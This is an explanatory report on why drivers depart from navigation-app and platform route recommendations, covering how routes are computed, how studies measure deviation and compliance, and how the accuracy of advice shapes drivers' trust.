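# What Drivers' Deviations from Recommended Routes Teach About Trust, Preferences and AI Advice

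## How route advice works and why drivers leave it

Route advice is guidance from software on which roads to drive or where to drive next. Commuters get it from navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze, couriers from the firms whose parcels they carry, and ride-hailing drivers from the platforms that find them passengers. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, reported that people drive more than a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps.

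Drivers are free to leave a recommended route, and often do. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan. They counted 153 departures from the recommended route, and only 12 trips had none. On 28 trips, the driver had decided to take their usual route before setting off. The reasons for departures ranged from blocked roads to a dislike of dark streets, so using them to improve a software advisor requires identifying which reason applied.

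### From road map to recommendation

Navigation software starts from a graph, a network of points and the links between them. In the simplest version, which *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks* (2026) applies to the city of Kingston, intersections are the points, roads are the links, and each link has a weight that reflects distance, speed limit and traffic. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a graph in which each road segment is a point and each permitted turn is a link, so the software can assign weights to turns as well as roads. That graph has about 200 million points.

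Each segment then needs a predicted time. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that joins about twenty segments, each 50 to 100 metres long on average, into a longer stretch. Its model predicts how long the stretch will take a car that enters it now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes, by combining live speeds from roughly the last half hour with average speeds for that time of day and week. To time a whole route, the software goes through the stretches in order, using the predicted time for each one to work out when the car will reach the next and which forecast applies there. The time of arrival matters because speeds can vary widely over a day. On a Californian freeway that Lau gives as an example, traffic moves at 65 miles an hour early in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon.

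If an app considered only time, it would send people down roads that few of them would choose. Engineers therefore add penalties, which Barnes and colleagues describe as hand-tuned, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Lau says Google Maps also considers how large and direct a road is, gets information about tolls and restrictions from local governments, and uses drivers' reports of closures. The app adds up the predicted times and penalties along each route and recommends the route with the lowest total.

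Suppose a commuter has two ways to work. The main road should take 24 minutes and the side streets 20. The software adds a one-minute penalty for an awkward turn on the side streets, but their total of 21 is still lower, so the app recommends them.

A city has far too many possible routes to add up the cost of each one. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic alternative, works outward from the starting point. It lists the places it has reached, with the lowest cost found so far for each, and always extends the lowest-cost place next. The search can stop when the destination has the lowest cost left on the list, because no road has a negative cost and every unexplored route must therefore cost at least as much. To make this fast enough for live requests, Barnes and colleagues describe computing the cost of every link in advance and preparing shortcuts across the network, which leaves only a quick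 search when a driver asks for a route.

Navigation software detects that a car has left the route by matching each new position to a road and comparing it with the planned path. HERE's *Handle route deviations*, a guide for developers using the company's mapping software, suggests waiting for about three off-route positions before responding. The app can then compute a new route to the destination or guide the driver back to the old one. HERE acknowledges that drivers leave routes both accidentally and intentionally, but it generally recommends guiding them back, which preserves the route they chose at the start. *Route updates and rerouting*, a similar guide from Mapbox, describes software that requests a new route automatically. Rerouting does not by itself change how the software weights each road, so a driver who has just avoided a street on purpose may well be told at the next corner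 to turn back towards it.

### Advice on roads, stops and passengers

Research on drivers' deviations covers three different kinds of advice, and bad advice costs different people in each.

A driver using a navigation app knows the destination and wants only the way there. If the route is poor, the driver loses time and pays for the fuel and any toll. One of Samson and Sumi's participants had followed Waze onto the same small road several times and got stuck there. He now checks that each recommended route avoids it. Following the advice can also delay other people, because drivers who all take the same shortcut slow one another down.

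Delivery firms also advise couriers on the order of stops. Finding the quickest order is the travelling salesman problem, which is famously hard. Twenty addresses can be visited in more than two quintillion orders. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, point out that couriers keep full control over where they go next. A courier can therefore depart from the plan at every stop, and each departure means solving the problem again for the remaining parcels. These choices matter to the firm because the last leg accounts for about half the cost of delivering a package. The firm bears most of the loss from a bad order of stops if it pays couriers by the hour, but payment per parcel shifts that loss to them. Customers may wait longer in either case.

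A ride-hailing driver between passengers has no destination yet, so the platform recommends an area, or a route through one, where the next passenger is likely to be. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied such advice on a large Asian platform. The platform designed the advice to make the whole system more efficient. A driver who follows it and finds no passenger has spent time and fuel without earning a fare. The platform loses much less from one wasted trip, and it can gain from having cars spread across the city even when a particular driver loses out. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Interventions of Strategic Driver Relocation for Ride-Hailing Platforms*, therefore ask what subsidies would lead drivers to choose the movements that are best for the platform.

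### Deviation, override and compliance

Without advice, the commuter would take the main road, so that is her default route. The side streets the app showed her are the recommended route. If she takes them because the app recommended them, that is compliance, which some studies call adherence.

Suppose she drives along the main road instead. She has deviated, because a deviation is any difference between the route driven and the recommended one, whatever the cause. An override is a deliberate departure from a recommendation that the driver has seen, so she overrode the app if she looked at the side streets and decided against them, but not if she meant to take them and missed the turning. Researchers also use "deviation" for departures from a benchmark route, which they calculate afterwards as the best one, and many of the deviations they measure are from routes the driver never saw.

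Agreement is just as hard to interpret. If the app had recommended the main road and she had taken it, she might have been following the advice or might have chosen that road anyway. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models evacuations in which each traveller either follows the planner's route or falls back on a default. When the two routes coincide, the planner sees where the traveller went but cannot tell whether the advice had any influence. The planner can learn about compliance only from advice that differs from the default, so a commuter whose app always recommends the route she would take anyway may never have followed its advice.

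Calibrated trust means relying on advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not when it is worse. A commuter with calibrated trust takes the side streets when a crash has closed the main road and only the app has a report of it, but stays on the main road when she can see that it is clear and the app's traffic data are out of date. So a high rate of compliance is not evidence of calibration. One of Samson and Sumi's drivers said that she always follows the suggested route, which is a good policy only if the app always has the better route.

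### What a deviation can mean

Sometimes the software is wrong about the road. Drivers in Samson and Sumi's study came across blocked streets and gated communities that the app had treated as open. Barnes and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The marking counted against the road in the route calculation, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. A driver who left the recommended route to go through the gate would have been right. Traffic data can also mislead. An app sent one of Samson and Sumi's participants on a route almost twice as long as his usual one, apparently because it showed heavy traffic on part of the usual road. He ignored it and found the road clear. Samson and Sumi suspect that cars waiting at a long traffic light had looked like a jam.

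The software can also be wrong about what the driver wants, even when its map and forecast are correct. Suppose the commuter's side streets include a narrow, unlit lane that she would happily drive six extra minutes to avoid. To her, the side streets are as bad as a drive of at least 26 minutes, and the main road takes 24, so she overrides the app and gets the trip she prefers. Samson and Sumi's participants rejected narrow roads, badly lit roads and streets crowded with pedestrians. One of them would switch to an unfamiliar route to save ten minutes but not to save two to five. Others wanted a petrol station or a restaurant on the way, and one sometimes ignored the app because she did not want to become dependent on it.

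Such preferences can be hard to enter in a settings menu. One driver refused a toll expressway because the ordinary road was still clear. He had not switched on the option to avoid tolls because he could not judge the traffic until he was near the turn, and by then he was driving. According to Daniel (2026), in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, Google Maps now describes some of these trade-offs to drivers, such as a faster route with a toll or a longer one with less traffic. That helps when the app displays what the driver cares about.

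A driver who deviates may also be mistaken or acting from habit. In Samson and Sumi's study, familiarity played a part in the choice of route on 86% of trips, and a fast arrival time on only 18%. Trips with at least one deviation took about three minutes longer, on average, than the app's estimate for the recommended route, yet none of the drivers thought their trips had become longer. This is some, but not strong, evidence of error. The times varied widely around that average, and part of the gap may come from the forecast, since the comparison is between a real journey and an estimate. A longer trip may also have been a good choice if it was an easier drive. Habit is hard to classify for the same reason, because a driver may choose a familiar road out of laziness or because they dislike surprises.

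A driver can also understand the advice and have good reason to refuse it, because following it would mainly benefit someone else. If an app sends some commuters through side streets to relieve the main road, they might arrive two minutes later so that everyone else can arrive sooner. Their route is system-optimal, meaning that it reduces total travel time across all drivers, but no correction to the map would make it attractive to them. Liu and colleagues see the same difficulty in algorithms that put system-wide objectives first, which can misalign incentives and confuse users.

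Finally, the driver may have tried to follow the advice and failed. One participant in the Samson and Sumi study heard an instruction to turn right in 100 metres, found four corners close together and missed the correct one. Another was stuck in the left lane, with trucks beside her, because no instruction had told her to move over. Most of the 153 deviations were deliberate, but the apps treated them as missed turns and directed drivers back to the route. Some drivers kept ignoring the new instructions, so what may have been a single decision produced a cluster of deviations in one area.

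These explanations overlap. When Samson and Sumi showed drivers video of their deviations and asked about them, the drivers cited more than one factor for about half. An app normally has only the path and perhaps a record of what was on the screen.

The ambiguity matters more once software adapts to its user. One of Samson and Sumi's drivers left Waze running for months while he drove his regular route, believing it would learn to suggest that route first, but it did not. In July, *Waze rolls out new customization features and more Gemini updates* (Berkovich, 2026) announced that Waze had begun to suggest routes based on a driver's previous trips, with an option to switch this off. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) warns that a model can reproduce the paths people take without recovering what they value, and that unavailable alternatives and observation errors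 can distort its estimate of their tastes. If roadworks kept the commuter off the side streets for a week, an app could wrongly record a preference for main roads and stop offering her the faster route after the work was finished.

If a driver leaves the route because a road is closed, the advisor should correct its map. If the driver dislikes dark lanes, it should change the penalty it gives them for that driver. If incentives conflict, payment might help, and if the driver missed a turn, the instruction should come earlier. An advisor that learns from being overridden has to decide which of these changes to make, and how large they should be, even though any of these causes could have produced the same path on the map.

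## How a deviation is measured

Published deviation rates range from roughly 30% of trips, in one set of records from Seoul, to 82% (53 of 65) of the trips that Samson and Sumi recorded. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between drivers, but the researchers also counted deviations in different ways, which alone can change a rate by tens of percentage points.

### Routes on the screen and routes computed later

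The most direct method is to record the route the app displayed and compare it with the route driven. *R4* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used records from Amap, a Chinese navigation service, covering 29.7 million trips in Beijing by 5.2 million people. The records include the route Amap ranked first, the route the user picked and the route the user drove. Users left the route they had picked on 33% of trips.

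That rate excludes some overrides. Cheng and colleagues count no deviation when a user turns down Amap's main recommendation, picks the second route and drives it to the end. They also removed trips on which the user left the route for personal reasons, such as refuelling or a change of destination. In live tests they tried several ways of ranking routes, each on roughly 80,000 recommendations. The deviation rate was 36% for their own model and 46% for a rule that always recommended the shortest route. Even 36% is higher than the rate in the records, possibly because the live figures include the kinds of trips they had removed.

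Motorways have few exits, so a company could lower the deviation rate by sending more drivers along them, without recommending better routes. Cheng and colleagues checked for this and found that their model's routes had slightly less motorway than a simpler model's (5.6 km against 5.7) and nearly as many turns. The fall in deviations from 38.6% to 36.2% therefore probably had another cause.

Lee, Son and colleagues (2010), in *The Analysis of drivers' compliance rate in car navigation systems*, used similar records of about 26,000 route requests to T-map, a Korean service, from a weekday and a Sunday. They report compliance of 68% in the weekday peak, 73% at other times on the weekday and 69% on the Sunday. Strictly, these are rates of agreement, since some of those drivers would have taken the recommended route without advice. Samson and Sumi asked participants to record their phone screens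 instead of using company records. They then traced the first recommended route, the route driven and each new route the app suggested on the way.

Researchers outside the navigation companies often have only GPS tracks, so they compute a benchmark route afterwards. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, fitted GPS recorders to commuters' cars around Minneapolis and St Paul in 2008 and recovered data from 143 cars. They estimated average speeds on each road from the cars' movements, then calculated the fastest route for each of 25,157 trips. Drivers took exactly that route on 34% of all trips, but on only 13.5% of the 6,059 commutes. Short trips raise the overall figure because they often have only one sensible route.

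Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, followed 526 private cars in four European cities for up to 18 months. They grouped each driver's repeated trips between the same two places and requested up to three routes between those places from a popular online routing service. About 53% of the drivers' favourite routes differed from the service's first suggestion. For about 34% of these routine journeys, the drivers' routes matched none of its suggestions.

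Neither team knew whether a driver had seen a recommendation. Samson and Sumi raise this objection to Zhu and Levinson's study. A driver who followed an app's route could still be counted as deviating. Zhu and Levinson calculated the fastest routes from speeds averaged over several weeks, so if a crash blocked the usual road one morning and an app led a driver around it, the trip would count as a departure from the fastest route. Their results are good evidence that people do not simply minimise average travel time, but they don't show how people respond to advice.

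The measured deviation rate also depends on the benchmark route. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (Yildirimoglu and Kahraman, 2018) used one weekday of GPS data from taxis carrying passengers in Shenzhen. About 28% of trips exactly matched the route that was fastest for the taxi itself, while only 18% of the same trips matched a route chosen to reduce total travel time for everyone.

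Some studies compare navigation records with a benchmark route. *Personalized Route Recommendation Based on User Habits for Vehicle Navigation* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a month of trips by 10,000 private-car drivers who used a navigation service in Chinese cities. In a test set of about 25,600 trips, an average of 39% of the distance driven was off the candidate route with the shortest predicted time. These drivers were using navigation, but the route they had chosen to follow was not necessarily the fastest candidate.

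Companies also use past drives to test a new model before its release. In *Towards Full Candidate Interaction*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the routes their Amap model recommended had an 85.7% overlap with the routes people had driven, against 73.8% for routes with the shortest predicted time. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* also judges routes by how well they match real drives. But people in navigation records had usually seen an older model's recommendations, so a new model can score well partly by resembling the old one. One variant that Guo, Wang and colleagues tried scored only half a point below the earlier model on past drives. When Amap showed the variant's routes to users, overlap fell by almost 5% and deviations rose by 3.6%.

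### Trips, kilometres, turns and stops

Suppose an app recommends a 10-kilometre route. The driver drives 12 kilometres to the destination, 8 of them on the recommended roads. The teams that had navigation records would describe this trip in four different ways.

| Team | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the driver left the route at all | A deviation |
| Huang and colleagues | Share of the driven distance that was off the route: 1 − 8/12 | 33% |
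| Guo, Wang and colleagues | Shared road divided by all the road in either route: 8/14 | 57% |
| Lee and colleagues | Driven distance divided by recommended distance: 12/10 | 1.20 |

Lee and colleagues' "route deviation rate" is a ratio that compares only length. A driver who took an entirely different road of the same length would score 1.00, the same as a driver who followed every instruction. The ratio averaged 1.08 on the weekday, and one standard deviation either side gives a range of 0.94 to 1.22. Lee and colleagues describe this as a deviation rate of 6% to 22%, although 0.94 means a trip 6% shorter than the recommended route.

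Researchers who count whole routes must also decide how close a match has to be. When Zhu and Levinson allowed a 10% difference, the share of trips on the fastest route rose from 34% to 40%, and the share of commutes from 13.5% to 21.7%. The same allowance raised the match rate in Shenzhen from 28% to 38%. Lima and colleagues used a cut-off of half a kilometre to sort a driver's trips into routes, so parallel streets a few blocks apart could count as one route.

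A mismatch may add very little travel time. About two-thirds of the trips in Zhu and Levinson's study missed the fastest route, but about half of all trips were less than 30 seconds slower than that route, and almost 90% were less than five minutes slower. The share of mismatches alone could therefore suggest much larger detours than most drivers took.

Longer trips give drivers more chances to deviate. If a driver follows each instruction 98% of the time, she will complete 82% of 10-instruction trips without deviating, but only 55% of 30-instruction trips. In Seoul's weekday peak, compliance was 76% on trips under 10 kilometres and 65% on trips of 10 to 30 kilometres. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to geography, such as the choice of bridge over the Han River, but the extra instructions on longer trips could produce the same pattern. The extra instructions cannot be the whole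 explanation, though, because compliance was also 65% on trips over 30 kilometres.

Counting deviations turn by turn gives more detail, but a few trips can make up a large share of the total. Two of Samson and Sumi's 65 trips had 14 or 15 deviations each, together almost a fifth of all the deviations counted. The deviation rate is also much lower when measured by the driver's decision at the start, because drivers set out to follow the recommendation on 37 of the 65 trips.

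Where a driver deviates can hint at why. Lee and colleagues plotted 187 deviations made during the weekday peak and found 51 in the first tenth of the trip and 30 in the last tenth. Many of the early ones came from drivers who joined the main road at a different point from the one the app suggested, which looks like a deliberate choice by someone near home. On the Sunday, the last tenth had more deviations than the first. Some of the drivers who deviated late had missed an expressway exit or gone to the wrong place near a landmark.

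For couriers, the natural unit is the next stop. Suppose the plan is to visit A, B, C, D and E in that order, and the courier leaves A until last. The courier may have made only one decision, to postpone A, but comparing the two lists position by position counts all five stops as deviations. Comparing moves from one stop to the next shows that the courier kept three of the four planned moves (B to C, C to D and D to E).

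Units can also change when one paper cites another's results. Tang, Levinson and Cheng wrote that their earlier research had found that fewer than 40% of commuters took the shortest path. The closest figure in Zhu and Levinson's results is 40% of trips of every kind, with the 10% allowance. A share of trips also differs from a share of people, because someone who makes many short trips is counted many times.

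### Errors from GPS and rerouting

GPS positions can be several metres off, so researchers use map-matching software to work out which road the car was on. Zhu and Levinson's software assigned each position to the nearest road that ran in the right direction and connected to the roads before and after it. This works well when positions are close together, and most of theirs were about 25 metres apart. Lima and colleagues had one position every 60 seconds, and a car at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in that time. They decided map matching would add too much noise, so they compared the shapes of the tracks instead.

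Repairing or discarding data can bias the result. Zhu and Levinson filled gaps in the satellite signal with the fastest path, which makes a trip look more like the benchmark, though they say such gaps were rare. In Shenzhen, Yildirimoglu and Kahraman lost about 20% of trips because the software could not find a feasible path. The remaining trips had similar lengths and durations, but the match rate could still be biased. For example, if a taxi used a road that was missing from the map, its trip might have been removed.

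Measured deviation also depends on how a trip is defined. Zhu and Levinson counted a new trip once a car had stood still for five minutes. If a parent stops for two minutes to drop a child at school on the way to work, the detour counts as a departure from the fastest route, but a six-minute stop splits the journey into two trips, each of which may match its own fastest route.

Rerouting creates a different error, because the recommended route changes during the trip. Suppose a driver leaves a 20-kilometre route after 2 kilometres to take an equally long road that she prefers. Within 200 metres, the app switches to her road and guides her along it to the destination. Only 10% of her drive was on the first recommended route, but 99% was on whatever route the screen showed at the time. The second measure counts nearly all of the 18 kilometres she drove on her own choice of road as compliance.

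Rerouting can also inflate a count of deviations at individual turns. Hamada, Nakajima and Kitayama (2014) found that car navigation often kept directing drivers back to the original route. Each time a driver refuses, the refusal counts as another deviation. Researchers can avoid both errors by recording the first route, every reroute, and when the app displayed each one.

### Agreement when the advice matches the default

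Even perfect records of the displayed and driven routes cannot show how often drivers comply. Guo, Shen and colleagues point out in their evacuation model that when the recommended route is also the default route, we cannot tell whether a driver who took it was following the recommendation.

A simple formula corrects for this. Let *d* be the share of trips on which the recommended and default routes coincide, and let *c* be the probability that a driver complies. Assume that drivers who do not comply always take their default, and that compliance is just as likely when the routes coincide as when they differ. Drivers then agree with the app on every trip where the routes coincide and on a fraction *c* of the others. The observed rate of agreement, *F*, is

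*F* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*c*, and therefore *c* = (*F* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

Suppose drivers take the recommended route on 80 of 100 trips, and it matches their default route on 60. They would have taken the same route on those 60 trips without the app. The other 20 agreements come from the 40 trips on which the app recommended a different route, so *c* is 20/40, or 0.50. Drivers take the recommended route on 80% of trips, but the advice changes their route on only half of the trips where it could.

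The correction magnifies small errors. If four of the 100 drivers tried to follow an unfamiliar route but missed a turning, then 24 of the 40 meant to comply, and *c* rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

The assumption that non-compliers always take one default is doubtful. Lima and colleagues found that drivers used a single route for only about a third of their routine journeys, although a favourite tended to emerge on journeys they made more than 20 times. Suppose drivers who ignore the app take their usual route 80% of the time and another route otherwise. Some of them will then disagree with the app even when it recommends their usual route. If the other route is never the recommended one, an agreement rate of 80% implies a *c* of about 0.62. If it is always the recommended one when the app doesn't recommend their usual route, *c* is about 0.55. Researchers who know the default can test the assumption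 by checking whether drivers ever leave a recommended route that is also their usual one, which the simple model rules out.

*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) instead assumes that non-compliers are equally likely to take any of the routes the app did not recommend, because its training data do not include the routes they took. With five routes and a compliance probability of 60%, each of the four other routes has a probability of 10%. Non-compliers in this model never take the recommended route, so agreement and compliance are the same. The 80 agreements in the example would mean 80% compliance instead of 50%.

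The other assumption, that compliance does not depend on whether the routes coincide, matters when *c* is meant to describe all trips. Drivers followed the app on 20 of the 40 trips where its route differed from their default. A driver might be more willing to rely on the app when it recommends the route she would have chosen anyway. If compliance were 90% on the trips where the routes coincide, the average over all 100 trips would be 74%. She might instead ignore the app completely on familiar roads, and if compliance were 20% on the trips where the routes coincide, the average would be 32%. The routes driven would be identical in both cases. It is safer to report 50% as the rate of compliance with advice that differs from the default, and to make no claim about the other trips.

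The formula also requires *d*, which is hard to know because researchers rarely observe the default. Guo, Shen and colleagues use the route that would be quickest on empty roads as the default. Taxis in Shenzhen took exactly that route on only about 28% of trips, so it can be a poor guess for everyday driving. If the routes in the example actually coincided on 50 trips instead of 60, *c* would be 0.60, and on 70 trips it would be 0.33. An estimate of *d* above *F* would make *c* negative, which would clearly indicate that the default is wrong or that drivers do not behave as the formula assumes.

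Past trips are a better guide to a driver's default route, but earlier advice may have shaped them. A commuter who learned the side streets from an app two years ago may now take them out of habit, so today's recommendation has no effect on her even though she goes that way because of the app.

### What a study should record

For each trip, researchers should record at least the recommended route, the alternatives shown beside it, the driver's default route, the route driven and the outcome. If they can ask the driver, they should also record the reason for the choice. Recording the alternatives lets researchers distinguish a driver who saw the app's first choice and picked the second from one who took a route the app never offered, and who may know a road that is missing from the app.

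The driver's default route, the one they would take without advice, is the hardest information to get. Researchers can ask drivers which way they intend to go before the app shows a route, or record some trips without advice. They also need enough trips on which the recommendation differs from the default.

The outcome should include the time the trip took and the time the app predicted for each route when the driver chose. Estimating how long the recommended route would have taken, using data from other cars that were on it at the same time, would allow a fairer comparison than the app's forecast. Drivers may not remember why they turned off a road days earlier, so it helps to show them video of the moment when asking for their reasons, as Samson and Sumi did.

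## How accuracy and errors change drivers' trust

A commuter who leaves the recommended route on one trip in five may be correcting the app's mistakes or making mistakes of her own. Her deviation rate would be the same either way, so researchers also need to know on which trips the advice was right to tell whether her trust is calibrated.

### The same deviation rate with different results

Suppose an app advises the commuter on 100 trips and, for simplicity, that she has only two routes to choose from each time. The app recommends the better route on 80 trips and the worse one on the other 20. If she deviates, she gets the better route only when the app is wrong.

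If she deviates on exactly the 20 trips with wrong advice, she drives 100 good routes. If she deviates on 20 trips at random, the app will have been right on about 16 of them. She then gets 64 good routes by following the app and 4 by deviating, for a total of 68. If she never deviates, she gets 80.

| Driver | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Deviation rate | Good routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
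| Deviates only when the advice is wrong | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100 |
| Deviates on 20 trips at random | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| Never deviates | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |

Measuring calibration therefore requires knowing both how often a driver follows correct advice and how often she follows wrong advice. Either rate alone can mislead, because a driver who follows all advice never misses correct advice, and one who ignores all advice never follows wrong advice.

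Let *p* be the share of trips on which the advice is right, *a* the rate of following right advice and *b* the rate of following wrong advice. The share of good routes, *G*, and the deviation rate, *D*, are

*G* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) and *D* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

Many combinations of *a* and *b* give the same *D*. A driver who deviates on 20 of 100 trips could end up with as few as 60 good routes, if the app was right on all 20, or as many as 100, if it was wrong on all 20. If it was wrong on 10 of them, she does as well as someone who always follows the app. At any deviation rate, deviating gives her more good routes than always following the app only when more than half of her deviations are from wrong advice. With an app that is right 80% of the time, this means she has to be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

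A driver who follows an app on 80% of trips because it is right on 80% of them is doing what psychologists call probability matching. The random driver in the table does this, and unless she can tell which advice is wrong, she gets 12 fewer good routes than if she always followed the app.

### Experiments with less accurate advice

Few cars had route guidance in the early 1990s, so researchers often studied it with simulators. For *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, Bonsall and Joint (1991) used one called IGOR, in which people travelled through a simulated road network by choosing an exit at each junction. *Requirements for route guidance in the Netherlands* describes IGOR sessions with around 150 people, who rejected the advice 31% of the time.

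Bonsall and Joint found that people accepted better advice more often. Acceptance also depended on how well they knew the road network, how reliable earlier advice had been, and whether what they could see supported the new advice. Advice to take an exit was easier to accept when the exit pointed towards the destination, had no queue and other drivers were taking it. Such cues let a driver reject some bad advice without knowing the best route, but they can also lead her to reject good advice, since the way around a jam may begin by heading away from the destination.

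Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz ran an experiment in which they directly controlled the accuracy of the information. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes it in full. They recruited 48 people who knew Seattle and sat them in front of two screens, one with video of the road ahead and the other with a map. Each trip covered seven stretches of road, and the map showed 33 possible routes. Before entering a stretch, drivers had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy. Drivers began each trip with a possible bonus of $15. A slow choice cost them up to $2.14, and running into heavy traffic cost them half of what remained.

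Everyone made two trips with fully accurate reports. On the next two trips, the reports were right for five of the seven stretches (71%) in one group and for three of the seven (43%) in the other. One trip in each pair was through Seattle and the other through "New City", an invented town with the same road network rotated 90 degrees.

After each stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100. They trusted it more when its reports were accurate, and more at 71% accuracy than at 43%. They also lost more of their bonus when the reports were inaccurate. Yet they asked the system for information more often when its reports were unreliable, about 35 times compared with 27 when they were accurate.

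The researchers concluded that drivers would still accept and use information that was 71% accurate, and advised designers to keep accuracy above that level. The evidence for this threshold is weak because they tested no accuracy level between 43% and 71%. A report of light or heavy traffic that is right 43% of the time is also less reliable than a coin toss, so it was reasonable for drivers to lose trust in it. Since the inaccurate trips always came last, practice or boredom may explain part of the difference between accurate and inaccurate trips, but not the difference between the two groups.

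More recently, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, told people the system's accuracy instead of letting them discover it. Their 54 participants rode in a simulated self-driving car that announced an accuracy of 60%, 90% or 99%. On some trials, the car then suggested either the longer or the shorter of two routes, and participants pressed a key to choose one. They followed its suggestions more often when the announced accuracy was higher, but always at a rate below that accuracy.

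Following a 60% accurate car less than 60% of the time was probably too cautious, because the participants were on an unfamiliar road and had little to go on except its suggestion. In an earlier survey by the same team, 315 people rated how good or bad it would be to take each route, both when the car suggested that route and when it suggested the other. Those ratings imply that following the car was the better choice on average even at 60% accuracy, whichever route it suggested. Zhang and colleagues did not tell participants how their choices had turned out, so the experiment did not measure how trust changes with experience.

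### How trust falls and recovers

In the Seattle experiment, trust fell after a wrong report and rose again when later reports were right. It recovered less in the group whose reports were 43% accurate, but those drivers had fewer chances to regain it. In the 71% group, the wrong reports came on the second and sixth stretches, with three right ones between them. In the 43% group, they came on the second, fourth, fifth and sixth, so after the first error drivers never had two right reports in a row on the same trip.

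How much harm an error did seemed to have little effect on drivers' trust. Average trust was 71.3 when the system had reported heavy traffic on a clear road and 68.8 when it had reported light traffic on a congested one, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) assumes that drivers lose trust faster than they regain it. For each group of drivers, its model totals the evidence for the guidance (α) and against it (β), with older evidence gradually counting for less. Trust is α / (α + β). Among drivers who rely on an app, a failure has a weight of 0.5 and a success a weight of 0.1.

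Ignoring the fading, suppose α is 8 and β is 2, so trust is 80%. One day of inaccurate guidance raises β to 2.5, and trust drops to 76%. Bringing it back to 80% takes 20 accurate days, which raise α to 10. It would take four if successes counted as much as failures. The imbalance also lowers trust in the long run. When guidance is accurate on 80% of days, α grows by an average of 0.08 a day and β by 0.10, so trust moves towards 44%.

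The weights are illustrative, not measured from drivers. The Seattle experiment shows that trust falls and recovers, but it does not establish that an error counts five times as much as a success. A driver might also reasonably react more strongly to errors if one bad route hurts her far more than a good route helps. That would justify more caution about following the app, but she would still be wrong to conclude that it was right less than half the time.

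An error lowers trust only if the driver notices it. In *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes* (2019), Li, Li and colleagues had 53 students learn simple simulated routes by travelling each one three times. The students then repeated each route with a GPS that gave the wrong direction at half the junctions. Those who got no feedback made the correct turn 87% of the time when the GPS was right, but only 52% when it was wrong. Most had said beforehand that they knew the routes.

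Other students saw the correct turn after each junction, and whether the GPS was right or wrong made no significant difference to their accuracy. Yet overall they did no better than the students without feedback, as both groups got about 70% of turns right. The students with feedback had apparently learned to disregard the GPS, which was reasonable when it was right only half the time, but it meant they also ignored its correct directions.

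Feedback on real roads is usually much less informative. A driver who follows an app into a jam knows that her route was slow, but not whether the alternative was slower. If she deviates, she rarely finds out how long the recommended route would have taken. She may blame the app for a delay she would have had on any route, or think she chose well when her own route took five minutes longer than the recommended one.

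Drivers can also stop using advice that has not become less accurate. Liu (2022), in *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter's Route Choice Habitual Behavior*, had 57 car commuters make 30 simulated journeys to work without traffic information and then 20 with predicted travel times. At first, the predictions moved most people from their habitual route to the best one. Their influence later faded, and some participants went back to choosing automatically, although the method of prediction had not changed. Liu offered a bonus that depended partly on never arriving late, but nothing for finding the fastest route. Checking the predictions also took an extra click, so participants may have settled for a familiar route that got them to work on time.

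Something similar happened in a Berlin trial of LISB, an early guidance system. Joint and Bonsall (1990), in *Questionnaire Survey of Users of the Dynamic LISB System*, found that drivers used it slightly less after it began adjusting its advice to traffic, which should have improved the advice. Bonsall and Joint later reported that drivers often left the recommended route on regular journeys, where they thought poorly of LISB's advice. They thought much better of it, and used it more, when looking for a new destination or driving in an unfamiliar area.

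### Trust in the app and confidence in one's own knowledge

The Berlin drivers may have been right that the system was worse on their regular journeys. But they also knew those roads better, and that alone could make them less willing to follow it. In research on industrial control rooms that the Federal Highway Administration researchers drew on, Lee and Moray found that operators generally leave a process to automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and take manual control when they trust themselves more.

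In the Seattle experiment, drivers trusted the system about equally in the two towns, but their self-confidence averaged 76.6 in Seattle and 71.7 in New City, so trust exceeded self-confidence by less in Seattle. When reports in Seattle were inaccurate, self-confidence was higher than trust, and the rule predicts that drivers would prefer their own choices in that case. Drivers might therefore override an app more often at home than in an unfamiliar town, even if they trust it equally in both.

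That extra confidence did not help them. Even when every report was accurate, drivers lost an average of $10.34 of their bonus in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They had asked for about as much information in both, so they seem to have made worse use of it in Seattle. The researchers suggest that drivers relied partly on their own beliefs about the city's traffic. Those beliefs were of little use in the simulator, because the experimenters had decided which roads would be congested. On real roads, a driver who knows when a school lets out may do better by trusting her memory, so the result is stronger evidence about misplaced confidence than about local knowledge in general.

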